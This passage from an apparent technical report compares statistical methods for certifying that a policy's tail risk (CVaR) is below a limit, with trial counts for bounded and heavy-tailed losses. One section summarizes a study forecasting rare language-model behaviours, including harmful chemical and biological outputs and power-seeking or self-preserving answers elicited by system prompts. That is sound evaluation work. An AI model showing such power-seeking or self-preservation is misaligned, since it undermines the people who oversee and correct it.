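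The weakness of Brown's margin is that it does not depend on the data. It allows for the noisiest distribution possible even when every observed loss is zero. Mhammedi and colleagues derived a margin that is smaller when CVaR is small. Write C for the true CVaR and L for ln(1/delta). For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − 2 × delta, C exceeds the estimate by at most

max(√(12 × C × L/(5 × alpha × n)), 3L/(alpha × n)) + C × (√(L/(2 × alpha × n)) + L/(3 × alpha × n)).

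The proof turns CVaR into an ordinary mean. CVaR is the largest mean loss that reweighting the outcomes can give, when the weights average 1 and none exceeds 1/alpha. The proof multiplies each observed loss by its weight from the best reweighting of the true distribution. These products are independent and have mean C. Over a large batch of trials the weights average close to 1, so the average product can't be much above the plug-in estimate, which is the largest average that reweighting the observed losses can give. A bound on the mean of the products therefore gives a bound on CVaR.

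Each product lies between 0 and 1/alpha and has mean C, so its variance is at most C/alpha. This is why C appears under the first square root. Because C is unknown, the tester checks whether values above the limit are compatible with the data. To keep the total error probability at 0.05, delta in the formula must be 0.025. A clean record then rules out every CVaR above 0.1 after about 12,700 trials, while Policy A needs about 130,000.

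### Shifting the whole distribution

Thomas and Learned-Miller took a different route. The cumulative distribution function (CDF) gives, for each value x, the probability that a trial's loss is at most x. The empirical CDF gives the share of observed losses that are at most x. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits the gap between the two at every x simultaneously. With probability at least 1 − delta, for delta up to 0.5, the empirical CDF is nowhere more than

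ε = √(ln(1/delta)/(2n))

above the true one. This holds for every distribution, continuous or not.

The worst distribution that the inequality allows is constructed by raising the smallest observed losses, a share ε of all trials, to the ceiling B. The CVaR of the altered list is the upper bound. Vincent and colleagues use an equivalent form that is simple to compute. They average the worst fraction alpha of the observed losses after replacing the mildest part of that tail, a share ε of all trials, with losses of B.

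With 100,000 trials, for example, ε is about 0.0039. The tail contains the 1,000 largest losses, and the tester replaces the smallest 387 of these with losses of 1. Even if every trial had zero loss, the bound would be 0.387.

For a clean record the bound is ε × B/alpha. Lowering it to 0.1 requires an ε of at most 0.001, which takes about 1.5 million trials. When n is below ln(1/delta)/(2 × alpha²), or about 15,000, ε is larger than alpha, so the replacement covers the whole tail and the bound equals the ceiling. A tester with 14,000 clean trials would therefore learn nothing from this bound, although 2,995 are enough to certify the policy by other means. Policy A takes about 15 million trials.

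The DKW margin ε does not depend on alpha, but Pariente and Indelman (2026) note in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* that CVaR multiplies an error in the CDF by the loss range divided by alpha. Since ε shrinks like 1/√n, keeping the multiplied error fixed takes a number of trials proportional to 1/alpha². However, ε is far wider than necessary in the tail, because the same margin has to cover the median, where the empirical CDF is much less accurate. At a point where the true CDF equals F, the standard error of the empirical CDF is √(F × (1 − F)/n), which is 0.5/√n at the median and about 0.1/√n at the 99th percentile.

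### Why the DKW bound wins in experiments

Thomas and Learned-Miller compared their bound with Brown's on seven distributions, by default using 10,000 trials with alpha and delta both at 0.05. They concede that their upper bound can be looser than Brown's but report that it was significantly tighter in most cases. This seems to contradict the counts above, where the DKW bound needs seven times as many trials as Brown's.

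The choice of alpha is part of the explanation. For a clean record and delta = 0.05, the DKW bound needs 0.073/alpha times as many trials as Brown's. This ratio is 7.3 at alpha = 0.01 and about 1.5 at alpha = 0.05. When alpha is above 0.073, the DKW bound needs fewer trials than Brown's.

Most distributions also don't look like a clean record. In the default setting, Brown's margin is 0.20 times the full range of the losses, whatever the data. The DKW bound replaces about 24 percent of the tail with losses at the ceiling, which changes little if the replaced losses are already large. For losses spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the replaced losses are the mildest in the tail and average about 0.956. The DKW bound therefore adds 0.24 × 0.044, or about 0.011, and Brown's margin is almost nineteen times as large.

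In general, the DKW bound adds at most ε/alpha times the distance from the observed VaR to the highest possible loss, and it does not depend on the lowest possible loss. (The original paper wrongly said the bound did not depend on the highest possible loss; Thomas corrected this to the lowest.) In the default setting, the DKW bound is therefore the tighter one whenever VaR is more than about 17 percent of the way from the lowest possible loss to the highest.

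A safe learned policy is the unfavourable case because its VaR should be close to zero while its ceiling represents a catastrophe, so almost the full distance to the ceiling counts. The experiments are good evidence for measuring spread-out losses at a 5 percent tail, but probably not for certifying that collisions are rare.

The coverage test by Vincent and colleagues on the swimming robot leaves a similar gap. It used 100 runs per batch, a 30 percent tail and a delta of 0.2. At those settings the DKW bound becomes informative after 9 trials, compared with about 15,000 in the standard case. With 100 runs, ε is 0.09, so the bound replaces 30 percent of the tail with the ceiling. In the standard case, every bound from 100 runs would have equalled the ceiling, so the test would have shown perfect coverage without showing that the method was useful.

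The settings were mild in other ways. The simulator's dynamics were deterministic, so the only randomness came from the robot's starting state. Vincent and colleagues also obtained their ceiling by clipping the cost at each time step, so their bound applies to the CVaR of the clipped cost. They call the CVaR and mean bounds "somewhat loose" at 100 samples and focus on VaR and failure probability in their later experiments.

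### Bands that narrow toward the tail

A natural fix is a confidence band for the CDF that is narrow where the empirical CDF is accurate. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) builds one by replacing the DKW inequality with the Berk–Jones statistic, which measures the most statistically significant deviation between the empirical and true CDFs instead of the largest one.

The construction has four steps.

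1. Sort the n losses. The share of future trials with a loss at or below the i-th smallest is unknown, but the binomial distribution gives a lower confidence bound on it. This is the order-statistics calculation that bounds VaR.
2. Make each of these n bounds stricter than delta requires, by the same amount, so that all of them hold together with probability at least 1 − delta.
3. Fill in the gaps pessimistically. Between two observed losses, assume that the CDF stays at its lower value until the next observed loss, and put all the remaining probability at the ceiling B.
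4. Compute the CVaR of the resulting staircase.

If the staircase lies below the true CDF everywhere, each of its quantiles is at least as high as the true one, so the average of its worst quantiles is at least the true CVaR. Steps 3 and 4 would give the DKW bound if step 2 used the constant margin ε.

For a clean record, only the bound on the largest loss matters. If delta' is the stricter error level from step 2, the probability of a nonzero loss is at most 1 − delta'^(1/n) under that bound, so about 1,000 × ln(1/delta') trials are needed. The simplest valid choice is delta' = delta/n, since the chance that any of n bounds fails is at most the sum of their separate chances. This gives about 12,400 trials. Berk–Jones needs fewer because it calibrates delta' exactly, taking into account that neighbouring bounds tend to fail together.

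Snell and colleagues also propose a truncated band for CVaR that ignores the part of the distribution below the tail, so only about n × alpha bounds have to hold at once. A crude calculation with delta' = delta/(n × alpha) gives about 7,300 trials for a clean record and about 35,000 for Policy A. Exact calibration can only lower these numbers. The truncated band therefore needs at least 200 times fewer trials than the DKW bound for the clean record and at least 400 times fewer for Policy A, with no extra assumption.

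Snell and colleagues used their method to set the decision threshold of a deep neural network on real datasets, targeting the mean, VaR, CVaR and a range of VaRs. They report that the method bounded the loss CDF well in all settings.

A band also has the advantage, not reflected in the trial counts, of covering the whole distribution at once. The tester can therefore compute the mean, VaR and CVaR from the same band and choose alpha after seeing the data. The truncated band allows this freedom only within the tail it was built for. With Brown's bound, the tester has to fix alpha before seeing the data.

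Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, consider both kinds of band for limiting the toxicity of a language model's responses. They treat them as conservative alternatives to the approach they prefer, which adds a multiple of the standard error to the plug-in estimate. (Their DKW margin uses the two-sided inequality, with ln(2/delta) in place of ln(1/delta). That takes 23 percent more trials, and an upper bound needs only one side.)

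The paper's preferred approach is tighter because its guarantee is weaker. Its theorem covers only the limit as the number of prompts goes to infinity, although the introduction describes finite-sample guarantees. The theorem also assumes that the losses have a continuous, strictly increasing CDF, which fits poorly with ratings that are exactly zero whenever the model declines to answer. Like any bound built only on the observed standard error, this one would certify a policy after ten clean trials in the standard case. The bands need more trials, but their guarantee holds at any n.

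### Fixing the threshold in advance

Another method meets the 2,995 minimum exactly. It starts from the minimization form, which implies that for any threshold x,

CVaR ≤ x + E[(X − x)+]/alpha.

If the tester chooses x before seeing the data, the excesses (X − x)+ are independent numbers between 0 and B − x. Bounding CVaR then only requires bounding their mean from above, which is a well-studied problem in statistics. If U is an upper confidence bound on that mean, x + U/alpha is an upper confidence bound on CVaR with the same delta.

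Everything depends on which bound for means the tester uses. Take x = 0 and a clean record. Hoeffding's inequality gives U = √(ln(1/delta)/(2n)), the same expression as the DKW margin, and therefore again takes 1.5 million trials. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) presents a tighter version for quantities between 0 and 1. If the observed average is a, the upper bound is the largest q for which

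n × (a × ln(a/q) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a)/(1 − q))) ≤ ln(1/delta).

The expression in the outer brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a pass-or-fail trial that fails with probability a and one that fails with probability q, so the bound is often called the Chernoff–KL bound. When a = 0, the condition becomes (1 − q)^n ≥ delta, the same as for pass-or-fail trials with no failures, so the CVaR bound, q/alpha, falls to 0.1 at 2,995 trials.

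Hoeffding's inequality and the Chernoff–KL bound therefore differ by a factor of 500 in the number of trials they require for the same average. Hoeffding's inequality allows for a variance as large as a fair coin's. At a failure rate of one in a thousand, the variance is about 250 times smaller, and the Chernoff–KL bound accounts for this automatically.

For losses that are either 0 or 1, *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* recommends always using the exact binomial calculation, the Clopper–Pearson bound. The two coincide when every observed loss is 0.

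### Betting against a high CVaR

Most excesses in a real record are much smaller than B − x, and bounds that exploit this do better still. Empirical Bernstein bounds use the observed variance, but their extra terms loosen them when n is small, so the usual version needs about 8,600 trials for a clean record. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) instead has the tester place imaginary bets against the claim that the mean is high.

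Here is how a simple version works for CVaR. Let Y = (X − x)+/(B − x), which lies between 0 and 1, and let q = alpha × (c − x)/(B − x), where c is the limit and x is below c. If the policy's CVaR is above c, the mean of Y must be above q. The tester starts with a capital of 1 and after each trial multiplies it by

(1 − Y)/(1 − q).

When the policy is over the limit, the mean of this factor is less than 1, so the capital shrinks on average. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean at most 1 reaches 1/delta with probability at most delta. The tester therefore certifies the policy if the capital reaches 1/delta, which is 20 in the standard case. With x = 0, each clean trial multiplies the capital by 1/0.999, so the capital reaches 20 at trial 2,995 if every trial is clean.

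For Policy A with x = 0.05, a trial with no incident or only a delay has no excess and multiplies the capital by about 1.0005. A dropped parcel multiplies it by about 0.948. If parcels drop in exactly 0.4 percent of trials, the capital reaches 20 after about 9,700 trials. The Chernoff–KL bound with the same threshold needs 24,400 because it uses only the average excess, which can be the same for many small excesses as for a few catastrophic ones. With a budget of 11,200 trials, Policy A has more than a 90 percent chance of passing the betting test.

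Ville's inequality, a version of Markov's inequality for processes, guarantees at most a 5 percent chance that the capital ever reaches 20. The tester can therefore check the capital after every trial and stop as soon as it reaches 20, or continue after a run of poor results, which the Clopper–Pearson test does not allow.

This bet stakes all the capital, so a single collision with loss 1 makes Y equal to 1 and reduces the capital to zero, and no later run of successes can restore it. If the tester instead multiplies the capital by 1 − 0.5 × (Y − q), the test needs about 6,000 trials with a clean record, but a collision only halves the capital, which takes about 1,400 further trials to make up.

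*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* proves that confidence intervals based on betting can be made tighter than Hoeffding's for every possible dataset once the number of trials, n, is at least 40 × ln(2/delta), which is 148 when delta is 0.05.

### Choosing the threshold

The fixed-threshold bound is valid for every x, but most choices of x make it useless. The next table shows this for Policy A with the full-stake bet. The middle column is x + E[(X − x)+]/alpha, the lowest value the bound could approach with unlimited data.

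| Threshold x | Bound with unlimited data | Trials needed to certify Policy A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | never |
| 0.04 | 0.256 | never |
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 9,700 |
| 0.06 | 0.076 | 11,900 |
| 0.08 | 0.088 | 23,100 |

Setting x slightly too high is much safer than setting it slightly too low. Each 0.01 that x falls below Policy A's VaR of 0.05 raises the limiting value by 0.186, whereas each 0.01 above it adds at most 0.01.

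The tester can't try many values of x on the same batch and keep the lowest bound, because that bound would be low partly by chance. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) handles thresholds chosen from the data by bounding how far they can be from the true threshold, given conditions on the loss distribution near the true threshold. A tester who wants a distribution-free guarantee can't assume such conditions, but has several other options.

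The simplest way to choose the threshold x is to use knowledge of the task. If ordinary delays cause a loss of 0.05 and larger losses are expected in fewer than 1 percent of runs, 0.05 is a sensible threshold. Another way is to set x from a separate pilot batch, then run the real test on fresh trials. With 1,000 pilot runs of Policy A, the tenth-largest loss equals 0.05 with probability above 99 percent. A third way is to list ten thresholds in advance and give each an error probability of delta/10. The lowest of the ten bounds is then valid, and a clean record takes about 5,300 trials if x = 0 is on the list.

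With betting, the tester doesn't need separate pilot data to choose the threshold. For a policy over the limit, the factor has a mean below 1 for every threshold x below c, so the tester can change x before each trial, as long as the choice depends only on earlier trials. The threshold can then settle near VaR during the test.

Combining Rockafellar and Uryasev's inequality with a bound on the mean to certify CVaR seems to be folklore, with no standard citation. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures* (2020) gives a closely related upper bound. It is the highest CVaR of any distribution, within an allowed class, whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the observed losses is at most C/n for a suitable constant C. With losses between 0 and 1, a clean record would need about 1,000 × C trials. That equals the minimum if C is ln(1/delta), about 3, but the method uses a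 larger C so that the bound remains valid when the tester checks repeatedly.

### The counts side by side

The table assumes losses between 0 and 1, a limit of 0.1 and delta = 0.05. In the last column, Policy A's outcomes occur in exact proportion to their probabilities. The fixed-threshold methods use x = 0.05 in that column and x = 0 for clean records.

| Method | Clean record, alpha 0.01 | Clean record, alpha 0.05 | Policy A, alpha 0.01 |
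| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brown | 205,000 | 41,000 | 2.3 million |
| Thomas and Learned-Miller (DKW) | 1.5 million | 60,000 | 15 million |
| Mhammedi and colleagues | 12,700 | 2,540 | 130,000 |
| Truncated Berk–Jones band | at most 7,300 | at most 1,450 | at most 35,000 |
| Fixed threshold, empirical Bernstein | 8,600 | 1,720 | 32,400 |
| Fixed threshold, Chernoff–KL | 2,995 | 598 | 24,400 |
| Fixed threshold, full-stake bet | 2,995 | 598 | 9,700 |

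Lowering alpha from 0.05 to 0.01 multiplies the DKW count by 25 and most of the others by about 5. Halving the limit c roughly doubles the clean-record counts in the lower five rows and quadruples those in the top two, because Brown's bound and the DKW bound don't become tighter when the losses are small.

This gap is smaller for worse policies. Suppose a pass-or-fail policy has a CVaR of 0.5, the limit is 0.6, and the policy fails exactly as often as expected. The Chernoff–KL route then takes about 33,700 trials, while Brown's bound takes 205,000 and the DKW bound 1.5 million. Brown's bound now needs only six times as many trials as the Chernoff–KL route, and most of that factor comes from the constants in its formula.

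The fixed-threshold counts also assume a sensible threshold, which the other methods don't need. A tester who doesn't know where the tail begins, or who wants to report CVaR at several tail fractions from the same trials, may reasonably prefer the Berk–Jones band. For a single limit chosen in advance, the betting test needs the fewest trials for Policy A, and only the minimum number if the record is clean. If an occasional collision is likely, the tester should use smaller stakes and plan for several thousand more trials.

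## What can be guaranteed when losses have no known upper limit?

The bounds compared so far apply only when the loss has a known upper limit. Some losses have no obvious limit, such as the repair bill after a crash or the squared distance by which a drone misses its landing pad. A tester then has to assume something else about large losses, and the number of trials needed depends heavily on that assumption.

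### No assumption, no bound

The earlier example of a one-in-a-million loss generalises to a proof. Suppose a procedure gives an upper confidence bound U on CVaR that is valid for every loss distribution, and we apply it to n trials of a policy whose losses are never negative. Let u be any number. Now suppose we alter the policy so that each trial has a tiny extra probability h of a loss H.

The altered policy's CVaR is at least h × H/alpha, so a large enough H pushes it above u. But with probability (1 − h)^n the extra loss never occurs in the n trials, and the data look the same as the original policy's. So on the altered policy, the probability that U is at most u, and therefore below the true CVaR, is at least (1 − h)^n × P(U ≤ u), where P refers to the original policy. The guarantee requires this probability to be at most delta. Since h can be arbitrarily small, P(U ≤ u) must also be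 at most delta. This holds for every finite u, so U must be infinite with probability at least 1 − delta, however many trials there are.

A bound on VaR still holds because it doesn't depend on the size of H. The alteration affects VaR about as much as lowering the tail fraction by h would. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures* finds the same contrast between VaR and CVaR when picking the least risky of several options. With unrestricted losses, any method that limits its error probability needs an infinite expected number of trials to find the option with the lowest CVaR, while the paper's method for VaR works for all distributions.

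### Clipping the loss

The simplest remedy is to clip the loss by counting anything above a chosen value B as B. With B = 1, for example, a loss of 300 counts as 1. Every method for bounded losses then works, but the guarantee covers only the CVaR of the clipped loss.

A limit on the clipped CVaR can still be useful. For example, a limit of 0.1 at alpha = 0.01 means that losses of 1 or more occur in at most one trial in a thousand. The certificate doesn't limit how far those losses exceed 1. That may not matter if a loss of 1 means that the robot is destroyed, but it probably does if losses are legal damages.

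The true CVaR exceeds the clipped CVaR by at most E[(X − B)+]/alpha, where E[(X − B)+] is the average amount that clipping removes. The trials alone can't bound this average, for the reason just given.

### Assuming a bound on a moment

One common assumption is that E[X^(1+lambda)], where X is the loss, is at most a known number M for some lambda above 0 and up to 1. With lambda = 1, M limits the average squared loss, while lambda = 0.5 gives a weaker assumption that allows losses with infinite variance. In the standard case, where losses have a ceiling of 1, the expectation is at most 1 for every lambda, so M = 1 is a natural substitute for that ceiling.

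The pass-or-fail argument shows what this substitution costs. If a policy fails with probability p, the moment bound lets each failure have a loss as large as (M/p)^(1/(1+lambda)). Its CVaR is then

M^(1/(1+lambda)) × p^(lambda/(1+lambda))/alpha.

Rarer failures can be larger, so the tester has to rule out much rarer ones. Solving for the p at which CVaR reaches c gives a minimum number of trials of about

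ln(1/delta) × M^(1/lambda)/(c × alpha)^((1+lambda)/lambda).

| Assumption, with c = 0.1, alpha = 0.01, delta = 0.05 | Failure rate to rule out | Loss per failure | Minimum number of trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ceiling of 1 | 1 in a thousand | 1 | 2,995 |
| M = 1, lambda = 1 | 1 in a million | 1,000 | 3.0 million |
| M = 1, lambda = 0.5 | 1 in a billion | 1 million | 3.0 billion |

For a clean record, clipping achieves these minimums. When lambda = 1, clipping removes at most M/(4 × alpha × B) from CVaR, because X − B is never more than X²/(4B). Here that limit is 25/B, which is 0.05 when B = 500. The tester then has to show that the clipped CVaR is at most 0.05 with a ceiling of 500, which takes 3.0 million clean trials. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* gives a more general limit on what clipping removes, M/(alpha × lambda × B^lambda), which is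 four times looser when lambda = 1.

The number of trials also grows faster as alpha shrinks than it does when losses have a ceiling. It is proportional to 1/alpha² when lambda = 1 and to 1/alpha³ when lambda = 0.5. A smaller M greatly reduces the number. With M = 0.001, the minimum is again about 3,000 trials for either lambda, because the worst case is again a loss of 1 in one trial in a thousand.

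The same 2026 paper states that the plug-in estimate errs by at most

(2/alpha) × M^(1/(1+lambda)) × (ln(2/delta)/n)^(lambda/(1+lambda)).

Setting this to 0.1 gives 14.8 million trials for lambda = 1 and 29.5 billion for lambda = 0.5. The rate agrees with the minimums above, but the factor of 2 should be treated with caution because the proof relies on "known results" for it without specifying them.

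When a learner picks the best policy from a class, the paper's upper bound replaces ln(2/delta) with d × ln(n) + ln(1/delta), where d measures the complexity of the class. The lower bound, for N suitably chosen policies, has ln(N) in the same place. Its proof assigns the policies different rare failures, with a total probability of order ln(N)/n, so that the learner can't tell from the data which policy avoids them. The two bounds match apart from constants and logarithms.

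### Where would the moment bound come from?

A moment bound can't come from the trials alone. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures* points out that two distributions can be almost impossible to tell apart and still have moments that differ by any amount. In a simulator with known input distributions, one can sometimes prove a moment bound from the system's equations. Otherwise, the paper suggests estimating the moment and adding a generous margin, but notes that this needs further assumptions that are just as hard to check.

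A tight enough moment bound might make trials unnecessary. The paper shows that CVaR can never exceed (M/alpha)^(1/(1+lambda)). With lambda = 1 and M = 1, this bound is 10, far above the limit in the standard case. But a proof that the average squared loss is at most 0.0001 would guarantee a CVaR of at most 0.1 without any trials.

### Assuming a light tail

Stronger assumptions require large losses to become rare very quickly. A loss X with mean m is sub-Gaussian with parameter sigma if

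E[exp(s × (X − m))] ≤ exp(s² × sigma²/2) for every s,

so its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. It is sub-exponential if this holds only for s close enough to zero, which allows heavier tails, like those of the exponential distribution.

If sigma is known, very few trials are needed, because the guarantee rests almost entirely on the value of sigma. The reweighting form of CVaR implies, by a standard inequality, that CVaR is at most m + sigma × √(2 × ln(1/alpha)), or m + 3.03 × sigma at alpha = 0.01. Only the mean, m, then has to be estimated from data, and its upper confidence bound is the observed average plus sigma × √(2 × ln(1/delta)/n). With sigma = 0.02 and an observed average of 0.01, three trials are enough to certify a CVaR below 0.1. With sigma = 0.04, this method could not certify the same policy with any number of trials.

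The formula uses the sub-Gaussian sigma, which is easy to confuse with the standard deviation but can be much larger. For example, a policy that fails in 0.4 percent of runs, with a loss of 1 for each failure and 0 otherwise, has a standard deviation of 0.063 but a sub-Gaussian sigma of about 0.30. Putting the standard deviation into the formula gives a CVaR of 0.20, half the true value of 0.4.

Published results for the plug-in estimate are less directly usable. Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk*, showed that for both classes the chance of a large error falls exponentially with n. However, their CVaR bounds cover only estimates that are too high, whereas a false certificate comes from one that is too low. Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, covered both directions. For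 small errors e, their bound on the probability that the estimate is off by more than e is

6 × exp(−k × n × e² × alpha²/(2 × (sigma² + VaR²))).

A tester can't use this bound to calculate the number of trials, n, because the constant k depends on the unknown loss distribution. The bound also suggests that n must grow like 1/alpha², but for exponential losses the large-sample variance is about 2/(n × alpha), which suggests growth like 1/alpha. The bound is therefore probably loose for thin tails.

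### Truncation and median-of-means

If losses are never negative, a heavy tail mostly makes the plug-in estimate too high. Suppose a policy has a loss of 707 in two trials out of a million and no loss otherwise. Its average squared loss is 1 and its CVaR at alpha = 0.01 is 0.14. About 2 percent of batches of 10,000 trials contain such a loss, and a single one raises the estimate to 7.07. (This also shows that the 2026 formula can't hold for overestimates. With lambda = 1 and delta = 0.01, it allows an error above 4.6 in at most 1 percent of batches. The same happens with lambda slightly below 1.)

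Large underestimates are much less likely than large overestimates. When lambda = 1, for a fixed threshold x ≥ 0, the average excess over x falls more than t below its mean with probability at most exp(−n × t²/(2M)). This follows from Markov's inequality and the fact that exp(−y) is at most 1 − y + y²/2 for y ≥ 0. A certificate can therefore use the ordinary average even when the tail is heavy. However, a single extreme loss can make an acceptable policy fail the test or look worse than a riskier one.

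Truncation leaves the most extreme losses out of the estimate. Prashanth and colleagues ignore the i-th loss if it is above (M × i/ln(1/delta))^(1/(1+lambda)), which rises with each trial. With M = 1, lambda = 1 and delta = 0.05, the cutoff is about 41 at trial 5,000 and 58 at trial 10,000, so the estimate would ignore a loss of 707. They prove that the chance of a large error again falls exponentially with n. The rate depends on alpha and lambda in the same way as before, but the bound has another unknown constant.

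Median-of-means splits the trials into blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of the averages, so a single extreme loss affects only one block. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* applies this to truncated excesses over a threshold and then minimizes over the threshold. The method also tolerates a small fraction r of corrupted records, with an added error of order (M × r)^(lambda/(1+lambda))/alpha. With M = 1 and lambda = 1, and ignoring constants, the added error stays at about 0.1 only if no more than one record in a million is corrupted.

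Both methods are risky if the tester forgets the error margin, because they discard the evidence that matters most in safety testing. The policy that fails in 0.11 percent of runs has a CVaR slightly over the limit. If its trials are split into 24 blocks of 125, each block has a 13 percent chance of containing a failure, so the median block average is almost certainly zero. No statistical rule can tell a corrupted record from a real disaster, so someone has to investigate the individual trial.

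### Extrapolating with extreme value theory

Extreme value theory estimates how bad unseen losses could be from the pattern of the largest observed ones. Its central result for this purpose is that for many common distributions, the excess over a high threshold u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X − u > y, given X > u) = (1 + xi × y/s)^(−1/xi).

Here s is the scale parameter and xi is the shape parameter. If xi is 0, the tail is exponential, and if xi is negative, the loss has a finite maximum. If xi is positive, the tail follows a power law and only moments of order below 1/xi are finite, so the average squared loss is finite only when xi is below 0.5.

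The tester picks u, fits s and xi to the losses above it, and records the fraction z of all trials that exceed it. For a tail fraction alpha below z and a shape below 1,

VaR = u + (s/xi) × ((z/alpha)^xi − 1),

CVaR = VaR + (s + xi × (VaR − u))/(1 − xi).

When xi = 0, these become u + s × ln(z/alpha) and VaR + s. If xi is 1 or more, CVaR is infinite.

Suppose 100 of 2,000 trials have a loss above u = 1, so z = 0.05, and the fit gives s = 0.5 and xi = 0.2. The tester wants CVaR at alpha = 0.001, where only two trials lie in the tail. The formulas give a VaR of 3.97 and a CVaR of 5.33.

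With 100 losses above the threshold, the usual maximum-likelihood fit estimates the shape, xi, with a standard error of about (1 + xi)/√100, or 0.12, so shapes of 0 and 0.4 are both fairly compatible with the data. The table adjusts the scale to suit each shape.

| Shape | Scale | Expected trials with loss above 2 | Expected trials with loss above 3 | CVaR at alpha = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
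| 0 | 0.58 | 18 | 3 | 3.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 19 | 5 | 5.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 19 | 7 | 8.3 |

The CVaR more than doubles from the first row to the last, but the data expected under the two rows are nearly the same. Only the expected number of losses above 3 differs much, and the actual number would typically vary by about 2 from batch to batch anyway. Reducing the standard error of the estimated shape parameter to 0.02 would take about 3,600 losses above the threshold, or 72,000 trials.

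That calculation assumes the generalised Pareto model is right. Lowering the threshold provides more data but makes the approximation worse. A more serious problem for learned policies is that different failures can have different causes. A tail fitted to a delivery robot's delays can't predict its collisions, because collisions are not extreme delays.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

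In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed test of this approach on language models. Most of them work at Anthropic, whose models they tested. They wanted to use an evaluation with a few hundred queries to predict the worst behaviour among tens of thousands.

The main idea is to get more than a pass or fail from each query by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that a random response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model almost always refuses might still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. One can sometimes compute such small values directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to a specific harmful text, without sampling a million responses.

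The forecast uses extreme value theory. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability q to a score, −ln(−ln q), and assume that the scores have an exponential tail, which is the generalised Pareto case with shape 0. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Under this assumption, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability follows a power law in the number of queries.

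In an invented example, the top 1 percent of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10^−6 and the top 0.1 percent at least 10^−4, so −ln q falls from 13.8 to 9.2, two thirds of its earlier value. Multiplying by two thirds twice more gives 4.1, so the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is an elicitation probability of about 1.7 percent. If the second probability had been half as large, the forecast would have been 0.6 percent.

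In the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues forecast the worst case from 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and compared it with the actual worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The comparison method fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, not just the highest.

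| Forecast | Average error in powers of ten, tail fit | Average error in powers of ten, normal fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The tail fit is clearly better, but its average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72 percent of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of 10. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28 percent were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The tail fit's forecast was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the normal fit. An upper confidence bound with delta = 0.05 would be too low at most 5 percent of the time.

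Results were better where the probabilities were larger. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers estimated elicitation probabilities by repeatedly sampling responses and checking each for a keyword. The average error was 0.17 powers of ten, and the forecasts were correct 75 percent of the time about when the highest probability would exceed one half. The researchers also tested whether system prompts, the developer's standing instructions to a model, would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error in the highest probability was 0.05. When no prompt in the evaluation had exceeded one half, which is when a forecast is most needed, the error rose to 0.14.

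Each evaluation drew its queries from the same source as the simulated deployment, so the experiments don't cover users who adapt their attacks. The forecasts also have no error bars, and Jones and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether another tail shape fits better.

An elicitation probability can't exceed 1, so the unknown here is the shape of the tail, not the upper limit. The threshold that one query in 90,000 exceeds is a VaR, and a distribution-free upper bound on it takes about 270,000 queries at 95 percent confidence. One of the study's forecasts used 900 because it assumed that the straight line continues. That forecast is therefore an estimate that depends on a tail model, not a guarantee. Jones and colleagues could check the assumption because their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the evaluations. They expect the method to extend to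 billions of queries, but checking a forecast at that scale would require running about that many.

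## What changes when the same data are used to choose or tune the policy?

The trial counts so far assume that the tester fixed the policy before the trials began. But developers often test several versions and keep the one with the best result, or adjust a setting until the test passes. A bound that is valid for each version separately may then be false for the version they keep.

### Choosing the lowest bound

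Suppose a company has 100 versions of a delivery robot's controller, and each fails with a loss of 1 in 0.11 percent of runs. Each has a CVaR of 0.11, above the limit of 0.1. The company gives each version 2,995 trials and certifies any version with no failures. A given version passes with probability 0.9989^2995, or 3.7 percent, which is within the guarantee's allowed error rate. But the chance that the company falsely certifies at least one of the 100 is about 98 percent.

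Vincent and colleagues describe the same problem for 100 identical policies, where picking the lowest bound means picking the luckiest batch. They prove that if each of m policies has its own batch and its own bound with confidence 1 − delta, the lowest bound holds with probability at least (1 − delta)^m. For 100 policies and delta = 0.05, that is 0.6 percent. Identical policies are the worst case. If the policies' losses fall in ranges that don't overlap, the best policy always has the lowest bound and the confidence stays at 95 percent, but testers rarely know that the ranges are separate.

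The simplest fix, known as the Bonferroni correction, is to test each of the M candidates with error probability delta/M, as in the earlier example with ten thresholds. All the bounds then hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − delta, so the tester can pick any certified candidate for any reason, including its speed on the same trials.

| Number of candidates | Clean trials needed per candidate |
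| --- | --- |
| 1 | 2,995 |
| 10 | 5,296 |
| 100 | 7,598 |
| 1,000 | 9,899 |
| 1,000,000 | 16,803 |

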